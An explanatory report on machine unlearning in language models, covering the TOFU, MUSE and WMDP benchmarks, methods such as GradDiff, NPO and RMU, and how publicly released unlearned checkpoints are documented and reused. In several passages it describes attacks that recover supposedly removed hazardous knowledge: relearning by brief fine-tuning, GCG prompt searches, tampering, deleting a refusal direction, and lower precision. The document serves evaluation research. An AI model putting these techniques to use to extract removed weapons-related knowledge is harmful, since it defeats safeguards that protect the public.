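# Comparing machine unlearning methods on publicly released unlearned models

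## What is an unlearned checkpoint, and how is it scored?

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen information from a machine-learning model after training. The information may be a set of records, such as one person's data or a copyrighted novel, or a whole subject, such as methods for making a virus more dangerous. The model should keep its other abilities. Most current work concerns large language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. An unlearned checkpoint is the saved weights of a model after an unlearning method has run on it. Several research groups publish these checkpoints, and others who want to know which method works best often test them instead of running the methods again. How much these tests show about the methods depends partly on what a checkpoint's score measures.

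A simple and correct way to remove training data is to delete it and retrain the model from scratch on the rest. This is called exact unlearning. Training has random elements, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires an exact method to produce models with the same distribution as retraining would, not just models that agree on a finite list of test questions.

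Retraining a language model is too expensive to do routinely, especially when deletion requests keep arriving. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe two people who request deletion 31 days apart under European data-protection law. The company must meet each request within 30 days, so it cannot combine them and must unlearn twice. It is cheaper to leave the knowledge in the model and train it to refuse questions about it, but adversarial prompts can bypass refusals. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore argue for unlearning, since a user who bypasses an unlearned model's refusals should still be unable to obtain the knowledge.

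All the methods below are forms of approximate unlearning, which usually involves a short period of further training that is meant to bring the finished model close to the one that retraining would have produced. None of them guarantees this, so each result has to be checked against a reference.

### A model that knows 200 invented authors

The cleanest case is the artificial one in *TOFU*. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with birthplaces, parents' occupations, prizes and book titles, and write 20 questions and answers about each. One is Carmen Montenegro, who writes mostly historical fiction. Because the authors are invented, no language model could already have been trained on facts about them. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, on all 4,000 pairs (trained it further, for five passes over the data). Its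 score on questions about the authors rose from 0.36 to 0.98 on ROUGE, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Llama-2-7B is the base model. The version fine-tuned on all 200 authors is the starting model. Unlearning begins from it, and any effect of unlearning is a difference from it. The forget set is the questions and answers about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, depending on the difficulty setting. If it covers 20 authors, including Carmen Montenegro, the retain set is the material on the other 180, which the model should still know after unlearning. The retain-only model is Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on those 180 authors alone. It is the result of exact unlearning and requires a second fine-tuning, which is practical only because the model learned about the authors in a short final stage of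 training that anyone can repeat.

The retain-only model still answers when asked for Carmen Montenegro's genre. It may guess romance, or it may happen to give the correct answer, historical fiction. Even the untouched Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on authors it had not been trained on, since a wrong answer can repeat much of the wording of a right one. Successful removal therefore means scoring the same on the forget set as a model that never had the information, rather than scoring zero.

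Maini and colleagues built their main measure around this. For each question $q$ they compute a truth ratio,

$$R_{\text{truth}}(q)=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\hat a$ runs over five wrong answers of the same form (one has her writing romance), $P$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $|\cdot|$ is the answer's length in tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The exponent stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. A model that knows the fact has a ratio well below 1, and a model that does not know it has a ratio nearer to 1. Maini and colleagues collect the ratios for the whole forget set from both the unlearned model and the retain-only model, and apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which asks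 whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. The p-value of the test is the forget quality. Above 0.05, by the usual convention, the test cannot tell the two models apart.

None of the four baseline methods passed that threshold with the smallest forget set, and with the larger ones, the models that scored well had become unusable. A p-value also depends on the number of questions. A forget set with two authors has 40 questions, while one with twenty has 400. The same real difference between two models is much easier to detect with 400 questions, so forget quality scores from different settings are not directly comparable.

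Since a ruined model can pass a test of forgetting, every benchmark also measures utility, which is how well the model still does on everything it was not meant to forget. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues compute three metrics (the probability of the right answer, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio) on each of three sets of questions (about the retained authors, real authors and the world in general). Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, which falls close to zero if any one of them does.

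MUSE uses the same design with real text. It fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on BBC articles from after August 2023, which are newer than the model, and ICLM-7B on material that included the Harry Potter books, which its original training data lacked. It also made a retain-only model for each. On questions about the news articles in the forget set, the starting model scored 63.9 out of 100 and the retain-only model scored 33.1. Two of the unlearning methods lowered the score to 0, about 33 points below the retain-only model, and the resulting models also scored 0 on the articles they should have kept.

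A third method, called GradDiff in this report, scored 31.0, close to the reference model's score. But its utility was 27.3, compared with 55.0 for the retain-only model, and it failed a privacy test. The test checks whether the model's loss (its error in predicting a text) shows signs that the forget articles were once in the training data. A model that behaves like the retain-only one scores 0, and GradDiff scored 108. Its loss on the forget articles had become abnormally high, which reveals that they were in the training data just as an abnormally low loss would. A model can therefore match the reference model on one score by coincidence, so their other scores need to be compared too.

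### When the knowledge was there from the start

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for knowledge close to, but short of, what an attacker would need. Li and colleagues assembled its expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and the published version has 3,668 of them. The starting model is an ordinary public one that already learned this knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training on vast amounts of text. Nobody has to train the knowledge in, so the starting model and the base model are the same. Li and colleagues used Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B.

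The forget set also differs: TOFU's is the exact text that taught the model about Carmen Montenegro, while WMDP's is a sample of writing on the subject. WMDP uses biology papers for biosecurity and material from the code-hosting site GitHub for cybersecurity, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. The unlearning method does not see the test questions, so it must generalise to them from the forget set. It is unknown which documents taught Zephyr-7B virology, and Xu and colleagues note that, in general, a request to remove a capability may not correspond to any identifiable training records. Building a retain-only model would require finding every contributing document in the pretraining data, removing it and pretraining again. No such reference exists for these off-the-shelf models. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) separates the two situations by marking, in its list of benchmarks, those whose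 target score comes from a model retrained without the forget set.

Researchers use chance accuracy in place of the missing reference. Each WMDP question has four options, one of them correct, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and unlearning aims to bring accuracy down to that level. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another popular starting model, answers 70% of the biology questions correctly, so its accuracy would have to fall by 45 percentage points to reach chance.

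Chance is a weaker standard than a retain-only model. A model that had learned ordinary biology and nothing dangerous could presumably still rule out some of the wrong options, so it would score somewhat above 25%, though nobody knows by how much. If one checkpoint scores 31% and another 25%, the first may have kept some hazardous knowledge, or the second may have lost some harmless knowledge along with the rest. Comparison with the retain-only model settles this question on MUSE, but WMDP has no such model.

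A broken model also scores 25%. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their GradDiff checkpoint reached exactly 25% on the biology questions, while its mark on MT-Bench, which grades written conversation, fell from 0.78 to 0.13. It could barely produce fluent text. To put forgetting and damage into one number they define an unlearning score,

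$$S(M')=\frac{[A(M)-A(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{A(M)-0.25},$$

where $M$ is the starting model, $M'$ the unlearned one, $A$ the accuracy on the biology questions, and $U$ a weighted average of utility: half MT-Bench, a quarter each for MMLU and AGIEval, two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. The denominator is the starting model's margin above chance. The starting model itself scores 0, and a model at chance with its utility intact scores 1. GradDiff removed all 45 points but lost about 38 points of utility on the way, and ended at 0.17. A method with the name of representation rerouting removed 44 points, lost 1, and scored 0.96. The formula lets a point of lost utility cancel a point of forgetting, one for one. That rate of exchange is a decision by Che and colleagues, and a hospital and a weapons inspector might each prefer another.

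Neither 25% nor a matching truth ratio shows that the information has been removed from the weights. It may still be there but be hard to elicit with questions. Many studies therefore add a relearning test, in which they briefly train the unlearned checkpoint, often on text related to the forget set, and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. Che and colleagues could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps.

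### The methods

The methods that recur in these comparisons differ in what they do to the model when it meets text from the forget set. The oldest idea is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on a text. GradDiff, or gradient difference, raises the loss on the forget set while it lowers the loss on the retain set, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GradDiff}}(w)=-\gamma\,\frac{1}{|S_F|}\sum_{x\in S_F}\ell(x,w)+\alpha\,\frac{1}{|S_R|}\sum_{x\in S_R}\ell(x,w),$$

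$$\ell(x,w)=-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p_w(a_i\mid q,a_{<i}).$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights, $S_F$ is the forget set, with $|S_F|$ examples, and $S_R$ is the retain set, with $|S_R|$ examples. An example $x$ consists of a question $q$ and an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens. The second line is the loss on one example, which is large when the model gives the correct tokens low probability. In it, $p_w(a_i\mid q,a_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer's $i$-th token, given the question and the earlier tokens $a_{<i}$. The positive numbers $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the relative weight of forgetting and retaining. Maini and colleagues in effect set both to 1, and Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tried values of $\alpha$ up to 10.

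In the running example, the first term makes "historical fiction" less and less likely as an answer about Carmen Montenegro. The loss on that answer can grow without limit, so the optimiser can keep increasing it long after the fact is gone, which damages the model's command of language. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents NPO, which replaces the first term with one that levels off as the forget answer becomes improbable relative to the starting model. SimNPO uses a constant instead of the comparison with the starting model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

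Other methods act inside the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its representation. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, scrambles these lists for the forget set and protects them for everything else. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

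$$\mathcal L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb E_{x_F\in S_F}\big\|h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x_F)-c\,u\big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x_R\in S_R}\big\|h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x_R)-h^{(l)}_{\theta_0}(x_R)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x)$ is the representation of a text $x$ at layer $l$, averaged over its tokens, in the model being trained, which has weights $\theta$. The frozen starting model has weights $\theta_0$. The texts $x_F$ and $x_R$ come from the forget and retain sets, $\mathbb E$ is the average over them, and $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is the squared distance. The vector $u$ has length one and a random direction, and $c$ scales it. *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) points out that $u$ is drawn once before training and then kept fixed. The first term therefore pulls the representations of all forget-set texts towards the same meaningless point $cu$. The second term keeps the representations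 of retain-set texts close to those in the starting model, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

Because the representations of all questions about Carmen Montenegro are at nearly the same point, the later layers receive little information to tell the questions apart, and the model answers wrongly or in nonsense. *Forget What Comes Next*, from November 2026, still counts RMU among the most widely used methods. However, RMU is sensitive to its settings. Dang and colleagues found that the first term fails to converge when $c$ is smaller than the typical size of the representations it has to move, which makes RMU less effective at the middle and later layers.

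RepNoise has a similar aim and makes the representations of harmful text resemble random noise. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, makes them orthogonal to the original representations. Che and colleagues also tested two related methods, RMU+LAT and PB&J. RMU+LAT adds adversarial perturbations to the hidden representations while RMU trains on the forget set. PB&J learns projections of the representations that hurt performance on the forget set but hardly affect other text.

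A gentler approach trains the model to give a different answer. IdkNLL simply trains it to answer the forget questions with "I don't know" or a variant. IdkDPO uses a technique from preference training to make the model favour such a reply over the original answer. AltPO uses the same technique with plausible false answers generated by the model itself, so the model might describe Carmen Montenegro as a writer of romances.

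UNDIAL and ELM train the model to match a new probability distribution over all possible next tokens. UNDIAL takes the starting model's predictions, lowers the probability of the token that belongs to the forget answer, and trains the model to match the result. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to imitate someone ignorant of the subject.

TAR, or tamper attack resistance, also aims to make unlearning hard to reverse by fine-tuning. At each training step, it simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. The relearning test therefore suits TAR better than accuracy straight after unlearning, and a comparison that reports only that accuracy will understate TAR's effectiveness.

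### Method, run and checkpoint

A benchmark scores a checkpoint, which is the state of a model's weights at one moment of a run. A run is one execution of an unlearning method with its starting model, data and settings fixed. To turn the GradDiff formula above into a checkpoint that can be scored, someone has to choose a starting model, forget and retain data, values for $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, the size and number of training steps, the layers to train and a random seed, and then decide when to save the weights. Everything on that list except the starting model is part of the training recipe.

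The distinction matters because scores change during a run. Maini and colleagues followed their models through five epochs (passes over the forget set). Under GradDiff, utility first dropped sharply while forget quality rose, then utility rose again as forget quality fell. The same run could therefore make GradDiff look destructive but good at forgetting if the weights were saved early, or mild but bad at forgetting if they were saved late.

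Every benchmark has a rule for picking the checkpoint, and the rule affects the results. In MUSE, training stops at the first epoch at which utility drops below that of the retain-only model, or after ten epochs if it never does. On the news articles, the starting model had a utility of 55.2 and the retain-only model 55.0, so a loss of 0.3 points was enough to end a run. Gradient ascent, which is GradDiff without the retain term, had a utility of 0 when the rule stopped it. Its utility must have fallen from at least 55.0 to 0 within a single epoch, so checking more often would have selected a different checkpoint.

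Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials of each method with different settings and chose which result to report based on a combination of forgetting and utility. Che and colleagues saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each run, with settings tuned so that forgetting would progress gradually between checkpoints. Their main table reports only the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. The 0.96 for representation rerouting, for example, is the highest score among eight checkpoints from one run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

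## Which unlearned checkpoints are public, and why are they reused?

Most public unlearned checkpoints are on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data. Every model there has a documentation page called a model card. Some publishers list the run's settings and scores on the card, others write one sentence, and a few leave it blank. Anyone can download and test a checkpoint with a blank card, but the result is hard to interpret as evidence about the method.

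### The main releases

The largest collection is the OpenUnlearning hub, where Dorna and colleagues have published more than 450 models. About 400 are unlearned checkpoints made from the same model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about a billion weights), which was first fine-tuned on TOFU's invented authors. The forget set is always the material on the same 20 authors. Dorna and colleagues trained another 60 models, without unlearning, to test the metrics. They trained thirty on the facts about the 20 authors, in some cases using paraphrased answers or biographies. They trained the other thirty without those facts, in some cases using wrong answers or the lives of real celebrities instead. A good metric should separate the two groups regardless of the form the facts took in training.

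Che and colleagues published 64 checkpoints under the account name LLM-GAT, eight for each of the eight methods in their study. All of them started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with WMDP's biology papers as the forget set.

Shir Rashkovits (user name shirasko) has a collection in which each model has supposedly forgotten one concept, such as baseball, cannabis or ancient Rome. It began with 67 checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The methods are RMU and three others (PISCES, CRISP and SNMF) that look for internal features tied to the concept and suppress them. The collection has since grown to 86 items, including *qwen3.5-2b-snmf-baseball*, which is based on Qwen3.5-2B, though the description still lists 67.

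*Unlearned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checkpoints on TOFU forget10*, by 9parthupman, is a much smaller set of eleven checkpoints. They use the same forget set as the OpenUnlearning checkpoints but have eight times as many weights. They cover gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, each at two or three strengths.

Developers of unlearning methods also publish their own models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offers one RMU model each for Zephyr-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-34B. OPTML-Group, which developed SimNPO, has released a TOFU model, *SimNPO-Unlearned Model on Task "TOFU - Forget05"*, and a WMDP model, *SimNPO-WMDP-llama3-8b*. Lapis Labs has released a TAR model, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-TAR-Bio-v2* (TAR-v2). In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) introduced the adversarial training that RMU+LAT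 adds to RMU. Their account has one WMDP model and two models meant to forget Harry Potter.

Bau Lab distributes ELM for Llama-3 as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the user adds to the original model. The adapter is 320 megabytes, while a full set of eight billion weights is about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Some of Rashkovits's models are also adapters, such as shirasko's *gemma-2-2b-it-crisp-baseball*. A user who attaches an adapter to a slightly different version of the base model is not testing the published model.

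| Release | Base model | Methods | Forget set | Unlearned checkpoints | Hyperparameters | Seed | Retain-only reference | Scores per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenUnlearning | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GradDiff, IdkNLL, IdkDPO, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO, UNDIAL, RMU | TOFU, 20 authors | about 400 | in the model names | – | yes | – |
| Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GradDiff, RMU, RMU+LAT, RepNoise, ELM, representation rerouting, TAR, PB&J | WMDP biology | 64 | in the paper | – | none exists | yes |
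| Rashkovits | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-2B | RMU, PISCES, CRISP, SNMF | one concept per model | 67 at first, now more | yes | 42 | none exists | yes |
| 9parthupman | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | TOFU, 20 authors | 11 | shared settings only | – | – | – |
| CAIS | Zephyr-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-34B | RMU | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | 3 | with the code | – | none exists | yes, for Mixtral |
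| OPTML-Group | Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimNPO | TOFU, 20 authors; WMDP | 2 | yes | – | its scores, for TOFU | TOFU model only |
| Lapis Labs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR | biosecurity | 1 | – | – | none exists | – |
| Bau Lab | Llama-3 | ELM | WMDP | 1 adapter | – | – | none exists | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, Llama-2-7B-chat | latent adversarial training, with RMU for WMDP | WMDP biology and cybersecurity; Harry Potter | 3 | – | – | none exists | – |

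A dash means the release's own page does not provide the item, though the accompanying paper or code may. "None exists" applies where the base model learned the material in pretraining.

Many image classifiers, by contrast, are small enough to retrain from scratch, so researchers can train a set of retain-only models and compare their outputs with those of a set of unlearned models. *MU-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that covers other media as well as images, found audio and video classification hard for existing methods. Unlearning Comparator is a visual tool for comparing unlearned image classifiers.

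### What the model cards leave out

Of the releases in the table, only Rashkovits's has seeds on its model cards. The seed is 42 on the cards for golf and both baseball models. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples, so nobody can reproduce a checkpoint exactly without it, even if they know every other setting.

The checkpoint names on the OpenUnlearning hub give much of the information that a model card normally would. One ends in "GradDiff_lr1e-05_alpha5_epoch10", which gives the method, a learning rate of 0.00001, a retain weight of 5 and ten passes over the data. The settings that all runs share, such as a batch size of 32, are in the paper. The names do not always match the paper. One RMU checkpoint has "layer10" in its name, whereas Dorna and colleagues list layers 6, 11 and 16, presumably because layers are numbered from zero in the code and from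 one in the paper. The card may add nothing to the name. According to Featherless' *unlearn_tofu_Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct_forget10_GradDiff_lr2e-05_alpha1_epoch10*, a page by a company that hosts models, the card of that checkpoint reads "More Information Needed" under training data and evaluation. A retain-only model, OpenUnlearning's *tofu_Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct_retain95*, has no card. The hub also has a separate dataset of evaluation results, but OpenUnlearning last updated it in April 2025, a month before the dates on the unlearned checkpoints, so it probably lacks their scores.

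Other cards are even shorter. The TAR-v2 README is 284 bytes, enough for two or three sentences. Savelli describes the gradient-ascent model *FAME_GA_llama32-1b-5-instruct-qa* in one line and links to a paper. 9parthupman acknowledges the gaps and offers the settings and measured behaviour of each checkpoint on request.

A card can also be wrong. The heading of OPTML-Group's TOFU card gives the task as "Forget05", the setting with 10 authors, while the model's name and the details below the heading give "Forget10", the setting with 20. Anyone who trusted the heading would compare the checkpoint with the wrong retain-only model, one trained on 10 of the 20 authors the checkpoint was meant to forget. The card is otherwise one of the better ones. It lists the learning rate and the three constants in the loss, and compares SimNPO's forget quality and utility (0.45 and 0.62) with those of the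 starting model (0.00 and 0.62), the retrained model (1.00 and 0.62) and NPO (0.29 and 0.55).

### Four kinds of release

The number of checkpoints in a release is not very informative without information about how they are related. Releases commonly contain one of four things: models from a grid of hyperparameters, successive saves from one run, the best model from a sweep, or a single model that accompanies a paper.

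To produce the OpenUnlearning checkpoints, Dorna and colleagues chose a few values for each setting and ran every combination. For NPO they used three learning rates, three retain weights and three values of a constant $\beta$, which controls how close the model stays to the starting model. They saved each of the resulting 27 runs after five and after ten epochs, so NPO has 54 checkpoints. Counting the same way across all eight methods gives 199 runs and 398 checkpoints. The paper describes 27 trials per method, but its listed settings give only 20 each for GradDiff and IdkNLL and 24 for SimNPO.

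A grid can show how a method responds to its settings, but only on one starting model and within the chosen range. The average over the grid doesn't measure the method's performance, because it depends on how many bad settings the grid contains. For example, a third of the RMU runs use a steering coefficient (the $c$ in RMU's loss) of 1, which may be too small for the forgetting term to converge. Dorna and colleagues took a similar view of their own collection. Before testing how well metrics hold up under relearning, they discarded every checkpoint that had lost more than 20% of its utility, because they thought nobody would use it.

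The 64 LLM-GAT checkpoints come from eight methods, each run once and saved at eight successive points. They can show the order of events within a run, such as whether biology knowledge disappears before fluency does, but not what another run of the same method would have done. Che and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their data points are not independent, so they do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

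The released run may also have been chosen from several. An early listing of TAR checkpoints by LLM-GAT includes saves from at least two runs, whose names give the number of outer training loops as 24 and 200. The published settings match the 200-loop run. Trying several recipes is ordinary practice, but it means that a release with one run per method can come from research that tried more.

Rashkovits's collection contains checkpoints selected from hyperparameter sweeps. The model card for shirasko's *gemma-2-2b-it-rmu-golf* lists the selected settings and the scores used to select them. The model answered 80% of the test questions about golf correctly before unlearning and 32% afterwards. Chance is 25%, so RMU removed 48 of the 55 points above chance, which gives the card's reported efficacy of 0.873. Specificity, which measures how well the model keeps knowledge it should retain, was 0.684.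 Accuracy barely fell on MMLU but dropped from 88% to 60% on related subjects. After a relearning test, the model answered 52% of the golf questions correctly.

A model of this kind can show what a method achieves when tuned for a particular score, but it is a poor guide to a typical run. The more settings someone tries, the better the best one looks, partly through luck. The golf model's card lists the best settings but not how many were tried. It does report the harmonic mean of efficacy and specificity on both the training questions (0.90) and the test questions (0.77), which helps check how much luck contributed.

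Even the best checkpoint from a sweep can perform poorly. SNMF on Qwen3.5-2B lowered accuracy on baseball, the target, only from 66% to 46%, while accuracy on related subjects fell further, from 66% to 38%. Rashkovits published the checkpoint with these scores, which is useful because a collection containing only successes would make every method in it look better than it is.

Single models include those from the developers of RMU, TAR, ELM and SimNPO. Each shows one result that the method can produce. If an attacker recovers the knowledge from such a model, the developers can hardly object to the choice of target, but one checkpoint cannot show whether the weakness belongs to the method or to the run. For example, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines WMDP checkpoints from six methods for a "refusal direction", a pattern in the representations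 that makes a model decline to answer. Only one checkpoint, from a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, had a clean one, and deleting it lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 0%. That could be how ILU-RMU works in general, and another run, even one that changed only the seed, would help to tell.

Individually released models do not always come from the method's developers. In *Unlearning*, J4Q8 offers NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr-7B, with separate models for biology and cybersecurity, as part of a project on breaking unlearning. The people who made these checkpoints also wanted to attack them, which is a reason to check the settings before drawing conclusions about NPO.

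9parthupman's eleven checkpoints are between a small grid and a set of single models. According to the model card, several are deliberately over- or under-trained to span a range of forgetting strength. The suffixes "_s" and "_w" mark stronger and weaker versions, but the settings behind them are missing, so a user can rank the two NPO checkpoints by strength but can't tell how far apart they are. The card also warns that both gradient-ascent models diverged. Their training loss fell towards −100, and they now produce degenerate text. This failure is expected when a loss has no lower bound, and a score of zero on questions about Carmen Montenegro would not be evidence of successful unlearning in either model.

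### Does downloading save much computing?

Checkpoints are usually reused because training new ones is expensive. 9parthupman says that no unlearned checkpoint with eight billion weights appeared to be public, and that training them is the main expense of evaluation research at that scale. The claim about availability can hold only for TOFU, since there are public checkpoints of that size for WMDP, including all 64 LLM-GAT checkpoints, TAR-v2 and one of the SimNPO models.

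The compute an unlearning run needs depends heavily on the size of the model. For the 1B version of TOFU, Dorna and colleagues report that a run takes 15 minutes and 20 GB of GPU memory. If every run took that long, a single GPU could repeat all 199 runs of their grid in about 50 hours. When comparing two or three methods at this size, compute is a weak reason to avoid running them.

Dorna and colleagues say that training a model with eight billion weights often takes several Nvidia A100 GPUs. 9parthupman used one with 40 gigabytes of memory, and usage peaked at 32.4 to 34.5 gigabytes. To stay under the limit, 9parthupman trained on one example at a time and stored the optimiser's running averages as 8-bit numbers. Dorna and colleagues trained the 1B checkpoints in batches of 32, so a difference between the two sets of checkpoints might come from model size or from the memory-saving changes.

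Searching for good settings takes more compute than a single run. Many laboratories can run NPO once on an 8B model, but they may not be able to do 27 runs for each of eight methods. The compute needed per run also varies widely between methods. In the TAR run by Che and colleagues, each of the 200 training steps contained 16 steps of a simulated attack, or 3,200 in all.

Downloading a checkpoint doesn't reduce the compute needed to test it, which can exceed the compute needed for unlearning. Che and colleagues trained on 1,600 forget examples, which takes 200 steps for one pass over the data at RMU's batch size of eight. Their strongest prompt-based attacks search for a string of tokens that makes the model reveal what it knows. One of them, GCG, took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes (single computations of the model's output). The passes differ in size, so this comparison is rough.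 A relearning test takes far less compute, at 16 passes or fewer by their count. The downloads are also large, since the 64 LLM-GAT checkpoints total about a terabyte at two bytes per weight.

### Are the developers' own checkpoints more faithful?

Developers know their method best, so their checkpoint should be a fairer test of it than someone else's reproduction. This could matter most for TAR, which is complicated to train. The best TAR checkpoint in the study by Che and colleagues had an unlearning score of 0.09, the lowest of the eight methods. Its biology accuracy was near chance, but it scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the starting model, and often struggled to write fluently. TAR itself may cause this damage, or the run may have used a poor training recipe.

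Che and colleagues could have checked this. They tested 65 models, including eight TAR checkpoints of their own and TAR-v2, the developers' public model, but they never report TAR-v2's results separately. Their main table shows only the best checkpoint of each method. If TAR-v2 was among the candidates for the TAR row, it scored at most 0.09, and the developers' model was no better than theirs. If it was not, the paper doesn't compare the two. The full results published with the checkpoints don't settle the question, because they cover only the 64 models that Che and colleagues trained. A separate result for TAR-v2 would have been the most direct evidence available on whether the fidelity argument matters.

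The "v2" reflects a developer error. On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa reported in *tamper-resistance*, the code repository for TAR, that the instruction-following data in the retain set was contaminated, and asked evaluators to use a newly trained model. Results from the earlier model therefore reflect the data error as well as TAR. If a comparison names only "TAR", readers have to guess the version from the date.

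For some comparisons, no checkpoint from the method's own developers exists. Dorna and colleagues point out that RMU's developers introduced it only for WMDP, and that nobody had implemented UNDIAL for TOFU, MUSE or WMDP. Every RMU checkpoint on TOFU is therefore someone else's adaptation of the method.

Most people who adapt a method try to stay close to the original. Che and colleagues began from the existing implementations and kept each method's choice between training full weights and training an adapter. But they tuned the methods for gradual progress across the eight saved checkpoints, which suited their study but which a developer who wanted only the best final model would not have needed. As a result, the same method name can cover very different settings. RMU's steering coefficient is 20 in the LLM-GAT run, 1, 10 or 100 in OpenUnlearning, and 1,000 in the golf model. All of these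 values may be reasonable, since the right one depends on the size of a model's representations, but a user cannot tell from the label "RMU" which one was used.

### One object for many tests

If two groups train their own NPO models and reach different conclusions, either the models or the tests could be responsible, but if both test the same file, only the tests can explain the disagreement. This is the best argument for reuse, and it holds even if the checkpoint is a poor example of its method. Reuse also lets others test a model in ways its makers cannot anticipate. In the study by Che and colleagues, members of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran an attack on all 65 models and kept it secret from the co-authors who had prepared the models.

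Dorna and colleagues use shared checkpoints to rank metrics instead of methods. A new metric can be added to the ranking only if it is run on the same models as the old ones.

It is less clear how far researchers converge on the same files. On one page of the OpenUnlearning hub with 30 unlearned checkpoints, 29 had between 6 and 20 downloads, and one NPO checkpoint had 254. CAIS's listing shows 201 downloads for the RMU version of Zephyr-7B and 4 for the RMU version of Yi-34B. Downloads are a crude measure of use, but these counts suggest that a few files get most of the attention and that researchers have hardly used the others as common objects of study.

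The file also has to stay the same. Rashkovits's collection changed size while keeping its description, and TAR-v2 replaced a model with nearly the same name. The precision of the weights can change too. 9parthupman trained in one 16-bit number format and saved in another. Featherless' *llama-3.1-8b-instruct-snmf-wmdp-bio* (2026) offers one of Rashkovits's models as a paid service in an 8-bit format, so researchers who query the hosted copy are testing a slightly different model from those who download the original. Earlier research found that lower precision can bring forgotten knowledge back, which is why Dorna and colleagues use a reduction to 4 bits as a stress test.

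### Do more checkpoints mean a larger sample?

The effective sample size of a release with 64 or 400 models depends on the question. If the checkpoints vary enough, each one can provide evidence about whether two metrics tend to agree. Testing whether RMU is better than NPO, however, requires separate runs, and repeated saves of the same run are a weak substitute.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how weak. If each run contributes $n$ saves, they are worth

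$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between saves from the same run, after subtracting the usual course of the method over training. It measures how far a lucky or unlucky run stays that way throughout. If $\rho$ is 0, eight saves count as eight runs, and if it is 1, they count as one. With an invented but plausible value of 0.8 they are worth 1.2 runs, and the 64 LLM-GAT checkpoints carry about as much information on this question as ten. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the release itself, because that takes at least two runs of the same method with the same settings.

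OpenUnlearning has a milder form of the same gap. Its 199 runs differ in their settings, and none appears to repeat another with a new seed. A user can see that one NPO checkpoint beats another but can't tell whether the learning rate or chance caused the difference. At this size, one remedy would be to run two methods ten times each, changing only the seed, which would take about five hours at 15 minutes a run.

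## What can be concluded when every checkpoint has the same base model?

All eight runs behind the LLM-GAT release started from the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct weights, so a gap between two checkpoints cannot be explained by one model having known more biology, or written better, before unlearning. Che and colleagues used the release to compare the eight methods. They found clear differences between some methods and almost none between others, and the order depends on what happens to the checkpoints before the test.

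### What the design holds fixed

Che and colleagues used the same forget data as well as the same starting model. The forget data consisted of 1,600 passages of at most 512 tokens from WMDP's biology papers. The retain data consisted of up to 1,600 passages, with the same length limit, from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then ran the same tests on all the checkpoints.

Raw accuracies can be compared directly when every checkpoint has the same base model. Here the base model answers 70% of the biology questions correctly, so two checkpoints that score 30% have both lost 40 points. If their base models differed, one might have lost 20 points and the other 45.

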